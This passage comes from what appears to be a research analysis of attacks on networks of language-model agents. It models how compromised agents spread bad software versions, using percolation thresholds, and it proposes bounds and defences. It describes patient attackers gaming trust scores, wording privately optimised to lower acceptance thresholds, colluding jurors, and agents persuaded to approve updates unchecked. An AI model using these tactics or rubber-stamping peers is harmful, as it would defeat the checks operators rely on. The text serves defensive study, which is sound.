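*To trust or not to trust* (2025), which proposes another trust system, argues that attackers who behave well at first are exposed once they deviate, because the system checks each message as well as the sender's record. This is plausible for attacks that the message check can recognise. Abedini and colleagues found that patient attackers did far better against frozen trust scores, which are no longer updated, than against no defence. Updating the scores limits how long attackers keep the trust they earned,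 but it cannot undo the first betrayal. DynaTrust also assumes that most jurors are honest. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group that dominates one area of expertise could approve its own members' messages.

### Thresholds that depend on the attacker

In the theorems, k is a property of the agent, but in the experiments it also depended on the claim, the source and the wording. An attacker who can make a bad version look routine may lower k from 3 to 2 across the network of 10,000 agents, which cuts the critical seed size from about 122 to 13. An attacker with a copy of the same language model could also test thousands of wordings in private and send only the best one, so a limit on repeated requests would not help. Any single measured value of k therefore tends to underestimate the danger.

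Some bounds still hold when thresholds and links both change. The upper bound uses a fixed network that includes every link that ever exists during the process, and it gives each agent its lowest threshold at any time and for any message the attacker might send. Running ordinary bootstrap percolation on this network from the same seed produces a set that always contains every agent that actually accepts.

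To see why, suppose some agents outside the result accept in reality, and let X be the first. When X accepts, it has at least as many accepting peers as its lowest threshold. Those peers are all inside the result, because X is the first exception, and the calculation includes all of their links to X. X would therefore have accepted in the calculation too, which contradicts the assumption that X is outside the result. The argument doesn't require agents to keep accepting, so the upper bound holds even if they can withdraw.

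The lower bound uses only the links that exist throughout and each agent's highest threshold. Every agent that accepts in this calculation also accepts in reality if acceptance is permanent and every agent eventually checks its messages. Similarly, one of the results for fixed thresholds in *Threshold models of cascades in large-scale networks* (2016) extends to changing thresholds only if no threshold ever rises.

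In the six-agent team with A and B compromised, fixed links and a threshold of k = 2, the lower and upper bounds are both A, B, C, D and E, so the prediction is exact. If the threshold can vary between 2 and 3, the lower bound shrinks to A and B, because C has only two endorsements at the start. If F might also open a link to D, the upper bound grows to all six agents. The calculation then shows only that between two and six agents will accept.

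The bounds are almost uninformative once one persuasive message can convert any agent. Every agent's lowest threshold is then 1, so the upper bound includes everyone connected to the seed. If the agents usually need two endorsements, the lower bound for a single compromised agent is that agent alone. For the network of 10,000, the predicted number of agents that accept then ranges from one to all 10,000.

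To make the upper bound useful again, an operator has to stop the lowest threshold from reaching 1. Software can refuse to install a version until two different agents have approved it, whatever the language model has read. But the approvals also have to be independent. If A can persuade D to approve a version without checking it, the software counts two approvals and lets C install it. Reviewers whose approvals count towards the threshold would therefore have to reach their verdicts before reading anything from their peers.
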